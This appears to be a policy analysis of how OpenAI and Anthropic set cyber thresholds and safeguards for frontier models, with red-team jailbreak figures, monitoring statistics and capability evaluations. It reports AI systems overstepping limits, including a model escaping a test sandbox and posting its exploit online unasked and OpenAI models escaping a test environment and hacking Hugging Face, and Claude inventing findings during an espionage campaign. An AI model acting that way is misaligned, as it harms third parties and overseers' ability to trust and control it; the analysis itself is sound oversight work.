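That conclusion holds only while the safeguards work, so the developer also has to show that it can respond quickly when they fail. Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably bypasses the safeguards on any request, and attackers benefit immediately. Each month of exposure adds $4 million in harm. If the developer fixes the problem within a month, the added harm for the year is $23 million, which is under the limit, but a two-month delay raises it to $27 million, which is over.

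In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer keeps testing after release, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and restricts access to the model if it can't repair the safeguards in time. They assume a one-month deadline, which they call arbitrary. In their simulation, risk took three months to pass the limit after the safeguards failed, because attackers needed time to complete their projects. They call their uplift model a toy with very uncertain inputs. Cautious inputs would make it safer to rely on, but could produce so many false warnings that developers would stop taking it seriously.

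### How OpenAI's safeguards compare

Under OpenAI's framework, a developer can claim that malicious users can't get the model to help, that monitoring will stop them before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access won't misuse it. OpenAI made all three claims for GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful actions such as stealing credentials, and to give only limited answers to risky requests that might be legitimate. In the monitoring system, a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model, the Safety Reasoner, decides whether their content is harmful or high-risk. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users, explains that the system sends some high-risk requests to GPT-5.2. OpenAI considers GPT-5.2 less capable at hacking, but Irregular's results for GPT-5.2 Thinking cast some doubt on how much protection the switch provides.

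OpenAI also tracks suspicious behaviour by account and can warn, restrict or ban users. Logged-in users have access to the model's full cyber abilities by default, but those who often use the riskiest ones must verify their identity to keep that access. At launch, OpenAI withheld full API access, which would have made it easier to automate the model's use at scale.

OpenAI published unusually detailed results for the monitoring system. The first classifier catches at least 90% of cybersecurity content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the Safety Reasoner caught 78% of prohibited user prompts and 89% of prohibited responses. If the two steps miss content independently, together they would catch about 80% of prohibited responses. Only 24% of the responses the Safety Reasoner flagged in this set were prohibited, so there were about three false alarms for each correct flag.

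OpenAI's red teams spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks of the Safety Reasoner and found six complete ones, or one for every 229 hours. In another 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases in which it should have blocked content but did not. OpenAI concluded that bypassing this component took a lot of effort. The AI Security Institute, however, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, it succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests.

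Ten hours is little time for an attacker planning a months-long campaign, although the institute's testers are far more skilled than most attackers. The number of tries is more reassuring. If every request was equally difficult, the jailbreak had a less than 1% chance of working on each try, so an attacker would probably give the account monitors many chances to notice. It is therefore crucial that the monitors act in time, but OpenAI published no test of whether they would.

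| What the example safety case needs | What OpenAI published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A defined attacker | A focus on sustained, well-organised campaigns | The attackers' skills, budgets and numbers |
| The effort needed to defeat all the safeguards | Red-team results for one component, mostly with earlier models | A test of the full system, including the time that bans add |
| A response fast enough to limit harm | A programme that rewards reports of jailbreaks, and a plan to fix them rapidly | A deadline, and evidence that harm would take longer than that |
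| An estimate of remaining risk | A judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it | An estimate and a limit to compare it with |

OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report may fill some of these gaps. The company withheld parts of it because the details could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, but a weaker reason to withhold a response deadline or a risk limit.

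The most serious gap is that the attacker is undefined. A company can plausibly hire testers who are better than a novice with $30,000, but it is much harder to show that they are better than a criminal group with a million dollars. OpenAI's High threshold is based on the scale of operations, so it covers skilled groups too. OpenAI also separates the campaigns it is most concerned about from "conventional cyber abuse", such as phishing and opportunistic ransomware. Its usage policies prohibit both, but losses from many ordinary crimes can add up without any one campaign fitting OpenAI's description of those it is most concerned about.

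### Dual use and trusted access

A safeguard argument is harder to make for cybersecurity than for biology, largely because many people have legitimate reasons to ask for the same help as an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a developer who wants to fix them or from someone planning to exploit them. Biology has dual uses too, but far fewer people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens than with testing software, so an AI company can refuse more biology requests while blocking less legitimate work.

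Monitoring is also harder when malicious requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 cybersecurity requests come from attackers, and a monitor catches 89% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 89 malicious requests and 4,995 innocent ones, or about 56 false alarms for each malicious request it caught. OpenAI acknowledges that such false alarms can delay the detection of real attackers, and that attackers might benefit from help it classes as low-risk.

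Clymer and colleagues identify two features that weaken their kind of safety case, and cyberattacks often have both. The first is having many routes to harm, because experts will struggle to write a set of requests that represents them all. The second is harm that can follow within days, because a one-month response is then too slow. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, which gives the developer time to react. A working exploit can do damage the same day, and the attacker still has it after the developer bans their account.

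To address dual use, OpenAI launched a pilot programme called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside the model. Individuals verify their identity online, and companies can request access for whole teams. Members can use the model for high-risk work such as testing a client's defences, analysing malware and researching cryptography. OpenAI still monitors them and can remove those who often seek help with harmful actions. Researchers who need more permissive models can apply to a separate, invitation-only programme. OpenAI also offered $10 million in free use of its models for defensive work.

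Verification deters people who fear being traced, and it gives investigators a name, but it can't establish what someone intends to do. OpenAI lists attackers who gain trusted status, and banned users who return under new identities, among the remaining risks. In an uplift model, these checks reduce the number of attackers with access or increase the time they need. Helping defenders instead lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, even if it was made with another company's model. That benefit could be large, but OpenAI did not measure it, and it depends on defenders installing fixes.

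OpenAI soon relied more on trusted access. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), in April the company introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users, and planned to extend its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. As OpenAI relies more on these checks, its safety argument depends more on how well it vets users. It had published no test results for this vetting when the model launched.

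### The dispute over OpenAI's own rules

Days after the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI denied this and said it was "confident" it had complied. The dispute is about harm caused by the model itself rather than by malicious users.

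The framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment" of a High cyber model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that its experts agreed.

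The text of the framework favours the critics. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy when it explains the risk, but does not make it a condition of the safeguard requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity in April 2025, long before the dispute, as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Under the framework, OpenAI can cite a lack of autonomy in its case for safety, but it still has to make that case and support the claim with evaluations.

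OpenAI's reply was a weak inability argument. It admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. Its own account of the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and its announcement of the trusted access programme described models that could work alone "for hours or even days". This evidence does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could carry out a whole campaign without direction, but OpenAI had treated the model as High because it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability. Applying the same standard to autonomy would have meant assuming that the model might be autonomous too.

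OpenAI did have some protection in place. It had been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for five months, and it saw signs that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring took place after the model had acted, and OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

The risk became more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the company was not running its monitors of model reasoning on those tests. The incident involved an unreleased model, so it provides little evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it strengthens the case for requiring internal safeguards before a developer has proof of a model's autonomy.

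Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the disagreement before the release. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 afterwards, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the office would not confirm or deny an investigation. By September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the disputed framework, according to Not For Private Gain. In May, OpenAI had published a separate, narrower document for complying with SB 53, which mainly covers models released to the public. A similar dispute about internal use might therefore fall outside the commitments the state can enforce.

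## Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's treatment of cyber risk

Unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold in its main safety policy. In April 2026, it nonetheless withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of the model's hacking ability.

### Cyber risk in the Responsible Scaling Policy

In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the formal thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the automation of AI research. If a model crossed one, Anthropic could release it only after adding the required safeguards and confirming that the model did not need stronger ones. Anthropic put cyber operations on a separate list of abilities to investigate. It promised to test models' cyber abilities, before or after release, and to consider tiered access for models with advanced hacking skills,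 but it did not specify any test result that would require it to act.

Anthropic gave two reasons for waiting. It did not yet know where to set a cyber threshold or which safeguards should follow, and it thought defenders' use of the same abilities might make stricter safeguards unnecessary. The second reason is stronger for cybersecurity than for weapons, because a software company can use a model to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own products. But it depends on defenders getting the model and installing the fixes before attackers can use the model.

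In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company admitted that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. The policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026), last updated in May, records later changes to the thresholds for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons, but no new threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the same two thresholds.

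This was still the position in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the model's system card, which covers cybersecurity separately from the evaluations under the policy. But Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's SB 53, a law whose definition of catastrophic risk includes some cyberattacks.

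### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic already had evidence that attackers could use its released models in large-scale attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

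The attackers chose the targets and built software that divided each intrusion into small tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms testing defences. Claude mapped networks, found and exploited vulnerabilities, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the main decisions, such as when to start exploiting vulnerabilities and which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

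If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many intrusions, provided nothing else limits the team. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting passwords that did not work. The attackers had to check its claims, which reduced the time they saved.

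OpenAI kept several models below its High threshold in late 2025 because they were too inconsistent. The espionage campaign is evidence against giving consistency so much weight, because Claude was unreliable but still useful to people who could recognise its mistakes.

The campaign is much weaker evidence about novices. The group was well funded, professionally organised and able to build its own system for directing Claude, although most of its hacking tools were standard open-source ones. Anthropic predicted that less experienced groups could now attempt similar attacks, but this case did not test that. There is also no success rate for the same group without AI, so the campaign is better evidence that Claude increased the number of attempts than that it made each one more likely to succeed.

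Some security researchers doubted that Claude had worked so independently. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to cooperate more than other users could. In its report, Anthropic did not name the victims, explain how it calculated the 80% to 90% figure, or include technical details that other investigators could use to look for the same attackers. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude, so the figure would leave out any work done elsewhere, and Claude's true share may have been lower. Even if Claude did only 50% of the work, the group could have run twice as many intrusions with the same staff.

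### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers with minimal human direction, and could often develop working exploits for them. It solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts at each, so the benchmark could no longer measure progress. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from short descriptions, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

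Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in the Firefox 147 browser. It gave the model 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found, and five attempts to use each to take control of the browser. Mythos Preview did this reliably, whereas Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts in earlier work.

Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two bugs, so the 250 attempts are much weaker evidence of general skill than 250 separate problems would be. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In total, it exploited four bugs, and Opus 4.6 exploited one. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other layers of defence, so a successful exploit would not have been enough to attack an ordinary Firefox user.

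External testers found similar strengths and limits in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours, but it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

### The institute's test of a simulated company

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", its 32-step simulation of an attack on a company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation from start to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

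Completing every step was new, and the three runs that did so account for most of that difference. They contributed 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so its seven other runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate: with three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded six times out of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded three times. Two equally capable models would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time by chance. The newer version also completed AISI's harder range, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

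The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker who used more tokens might therefore do better. But the range had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that, in the same week, British ministers published an open letter urging company boards to make cybersecurity a priority.

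### How large the advance was

Some descriptions of Mythos Preview went well beyond what the institute had tested. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* said that the model had found and exploited zero-days in "every major operating system and web browser". Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that general access would have given attackers exploits for essentially all software. Others thought Anthropic was exaggerating. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt, and the main dispute was whether older models could already do much the same.

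*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, answered its title question separately for finding vulnerabilities and for exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI thought some people had seen little difference between the two models because they were looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

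Mythos Preview completed 29% of its attempts at CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage attacks on which GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing two months earlier. This newer result is especially useful for comparison with OpenAI's decisions.

Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering vulnerabilities much less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they were also searching much harder. Suppose a company found ten flaws a month with an old model, then switched to a new one, tripled its spending and found 36. If discoveries rose in proportion to spending, the old model would have found 30, so the new model would be only 20% better.

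The extra effort mattered less in a test on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. But curl is unusually well checked, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at discovering vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

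This weakens the boldest claims about the model, but it does not undermine Anthropic's decision to restrict access. If attackers could already find plenty of flaws with older models, they were more likely to be held back by exploit development, where Mythos Preview had improved most. Better judgement of which flaws matter would also save attackers time. Epoch AI itself expected that wide access would force companies to fix vulnerabilities much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

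### From restricted access to general release

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this approach as differential access, or giving defenders a capability before attackers can get it. Anthropic monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block their requests, so its safety argument depended mainly on choosing trustworthy partners.

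Anthropic's stated reason was that the same skills could speed up attacks if the model were widely available. It added in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a more capable model to the public. The company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the two were the same underlying model with different safeguards. It kept this arrangement for later versions.

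| Model | Who could use it | Treatment of cyber requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected partners | Monitored but not blocked |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | The public | Risky requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers | Some safeguards lifted |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | The public | Strong safeguards |
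| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Vetted organisations | More permissive safeguards |

A jailbreak of Fable 5, the first public release, prompted the US government to impose export controls. By 15 June, less than a week after the launch, about 100 cybersecurity leaders were asking the government to reverse the controls, which Stan (2026) calls a ban in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. They argued that the controls took a useful tool away from defenders while a Chinese competitor filled the gap. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the two models returned around the start of July with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique in "over 99%" of cases. That is a large improvement against one known technique, but if 1% of attempts still got through at random, an attacker who made 100 attempts would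 have a 63% chance of at least one success.

By October, Anthropic had expanded its vetting programme to three levels of access, while the safeguards on its public models still blocked most cybersecurity work (Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026)). In November, it eased restrictions for public users. According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as before. Both could be true if Anthropic had mostly stopped blocking harmless requests. But the underlying model had also become better at finding vulnerabilities, so each harmful request that got through could do more damage.

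### What a formal threshold would have added

The decision to withhold Mythos Preview is good evidence that judgement can adapt faster than written rules. If Anthropic had written a threshold in 2025, it might well have relied on tests such as Cybench, which this model made obsolete. Instead, its staff looked at what the model could do to real software and chose a stricter response than OpenAI's High threshold would have required, since OpenAI can release a High model to the public with adequate safeguards.

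Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, so a general release would not have broken the policy. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require a pause. This did not commit it to pausing, and a company under more commercial pressure might not choose to do so.

A threshold could also have applied before release. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. The review was Anthropic's first of this kind. It was a reasonable precaution, because an early version later escaped a test sandbox on request and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit online. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires safeguards during development. A similar rule at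 Anthropic could have made the review compulsory and required it to consider whether thieves could steal the weights.

Developers still need judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a written threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research had begun to require more subjective assessments than it would like. Mowshowitz complains that outsiders can't tell what test result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the higher threshold for biological weapons, and describes such decisions as "a function of vibes".

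Even so, a vague threshold lets critics argue about whether a model has reached it. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for AI research, and can cite METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9. Nobody can make a comparable argument about cybersecurity, because there is no stated threshold. Formal rules also expose smaller failures. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some of them. It could identify the delay as a breach only because the policy contained a deadline.

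A threshold would probably not have changed the decision about releasing Mythos Preview. It would have been more useful in June, when Anthropic had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough to release a stronger model to the public, and in November, when it relaxed those safeguards. Anthropic could have stayed free to restrict a model early while committing in advance to conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as how long the safeguards must withstand expert attack. Outsiders could then have checked whether the jailbreak of Fable 5 showed that Anthropic had not met those conditions or that the conditions were too weak.

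## GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI placed above its highest cyber threshold

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was the first model the company rated Critical in cybersecurity. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview without a formal cyber threshold. OpenAI had a written threshold but still had to interpret its wording.

### Two ways to reach Critical

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" "without human intervention". The second is that it can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

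OpenAI gives no number for "many". The word refers to systems rather than flaws, so a model that found 50 zero-days in one browser but failed on everything else would not meet the condition. But testing dozens of systems would be slow, because each attempt can take days and the testers have to report any new flaws to the software's makers.

Targets can be more or less hardened, and OpenAI doesn't list the defences a target must have to count as "hardened". The High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened targets", so the Critical threshold, which says only "hardened", may imply a stricter standard. The word also means different things for different targets. A browser is hardened if an exploit has to get through several layers of protection, while a company network is hardened if its owners configure it well and watch it for intruders. A model might be able to defeat a browser's protections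 but not avoid detection on a closely watched network.

"Without human intervention" clearly rules out an expert who supplies ideas. It is less clear whether it rules out someone who chooses the target or tells the model to try again on a newer version. A strict reading could leave dangerous models below the threshold, because a skilled attacker who has to spend ten minutes a day directing a model is almost as dangerous as one who doesn't.

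OpenAI described the threshold more loosely when it announced its finding. It said that Astra, with the right tools and access, could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This wording omits "critical" and "all severity levels", and it allows some human guidance. A looser reading is cautious because more models reach the threshold, but it also means the Critical rating doesn't establish that Astra met the exploit condition as written.

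### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Uncertainty was enough to trigger stricter treatment, as it had been for GPT-5.3-Codex at the High threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also planned to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

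On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

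The threshold was probably only part of the reason for the pause, which Fortune linked to a commitment in the *Preparedness Framework*. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later wrote that the two-week pause followed that incident and gave it time to secure its training systems. Yet it had told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It is therefore hard to know how much OpenAI would have slowed down for test results alone.

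OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August under the new requirements. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model, first to a limited set of organisations, then over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and to developers. OpenAI had been preparing for a Critical model since early August, so it had more than those two days to get ready, but only four weeks passed between the first warning and the release.

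### Evidence for the exploit condition

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a description, the vulnerable source code and the fix, and tries to build an exploit. It has five attempts and gets full marks if any attempt lets it run code of its choice. The benchmark therefore measures only exploit development, not the discovery of flaws, which the exploit condition also requires.

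Astra may have scored higher because it remembered known flaws from its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra took control much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days.

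noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's score on the new version as 39% and treats the gap between 39% and 100% as a sign that the old test had stopped measuring ability. Some of the gap probably comes from the scoring. If each of 20 flaws counted once, as a success or a failure, the score would be a multiple of 5%, so 39% is probably an average over repeated attempts. A model that succeeded in 39% of attempts at every flaw would exploit about 92% of the flaws at least once in five attempts, which is how the original benchmark counts success. The true figure would be lower if Astra found some flaws much harder than others.

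Both versions test a single piece of software, so they provide little evidence about "many" systems. For a broader test, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra real, widely used software and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research.

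Within 12 hours, Astra developed an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. It also developed a browser exploit after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version they had tested lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The final exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Strictly speaking, the request to switch versions was human intervention, but it contained no technical help.

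This is strong evidence that Astra could develop zero-day exploits for hardened software largely on its own, but weaker evidence that it could do so for "many" systems, because OpenAI describes results for only two. Irregular tested a much wider range of systems.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Condition it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | Exploit |
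| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack current software and devices that contain no planted flaws | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | Exploit |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Plan and complete a simulated multi-stage attack | 27% of attempts | 59% of attempts | Novel attack |
| Zero Energy (AI Security Institute) | Take over a simulated company network | None solved | 11 of 11 completed runs | Novel attack |

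Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes new zero-days in a database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and a mobile device. The variety of targets supports "many". But Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict OpenAI's finding.

The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, so the browser exploit in its test would not have been enough to take over an ordinary computer. OpenAI's experts saw Astra defeat the sandbox as well. If popular products with their standard protections count as hardened, the two sets of results together support the claim that Astra met the exploit condition. The outside evidence does not support that claim if the threshold means what Irregular calls "fully hardened".

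Irregular's negative result is also fairly weak evidence. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, Elite, but a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still have about a 6% chance of failing all seven. The difficulty levels were Irregular's predictions, and they did not match Astra's performance well. Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones.

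### Zero Energy and the novel-attack condition

At release, OpenAI had less evidence for the novel-attack condition than for the exploit condition, because most of its tests involved one program at a time. Astra had solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, but those attacks were simulated. OpenAI did not specify which condition it thought the model had met, though its summary of Astra's abilities closely follows the exploit condition.

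Stronger evidence came three months later from Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security specialists recommend.

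GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 runs it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show Astra's capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get it to do.

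Eleven successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, but that would still be far above Sol's performance. The result also fits OpenAI's earlier ratings of High for Sol and Critical for Astra. The institute said it supported the Critical rating.

Whether the attacks were "novel" is harder to judge, because the threshold doesn't specify whether a new combination of familiar techniques is enough. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. They also found routes that the designers had not planned, but those routes could still consist of familiar techniques.

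No security team was watching Zero Energy, so it was not hardened in every sense. Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, which would have given defenders plenty of time to notice something. In Irregular's tests of evading detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, so Astra barely improved on Sol at the skill it would need most against a closely watched network. The evidence for the novel-attack condition is therefore good for well-configured networks but much weaker for those that a security team is also monitoring.

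GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also rated Critical, solved the range in a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The setup error that gave the newer model a head start may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI has no threshold above Critical, so the ratings don't reflect the difference in speed and cost.

### The case for releasing a Critical model

A Critical rating does not prohibit release, but OpenAI had to show that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It had made the same kind of argument for GPT-5.3-Codex, but this time it described the dangers more specifically: a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". The last could be closer in cost to NotPetya than to the hundreds of billions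 of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI seems to have designed its safeguards for smaller disasters too.

In the most widely quoted result, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the models alone, without the other protections used in public deployment. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol, because OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacking program that had not contributed to the training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise particular tricks. Cybersecurity was still Astra's weakest category, while it refused between 95% and 98% of the requests about biology and violence.

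A fixed set of prompts can't show how well the whole system would withstand an attacker who adapts. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four outside organisations then found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Those criteria include how well the model can still build exploits after a jailbreak. This is a more relevant measure than whether the model produces forbidden text, because a jailbreak that makes the model incompetent is of little use to an attacker.

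For safeguards outside the model, OpenAI relied on automated monitors and account restrictions, as it had for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a further tier, Daybreak Red, which offered a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for more advanced research.

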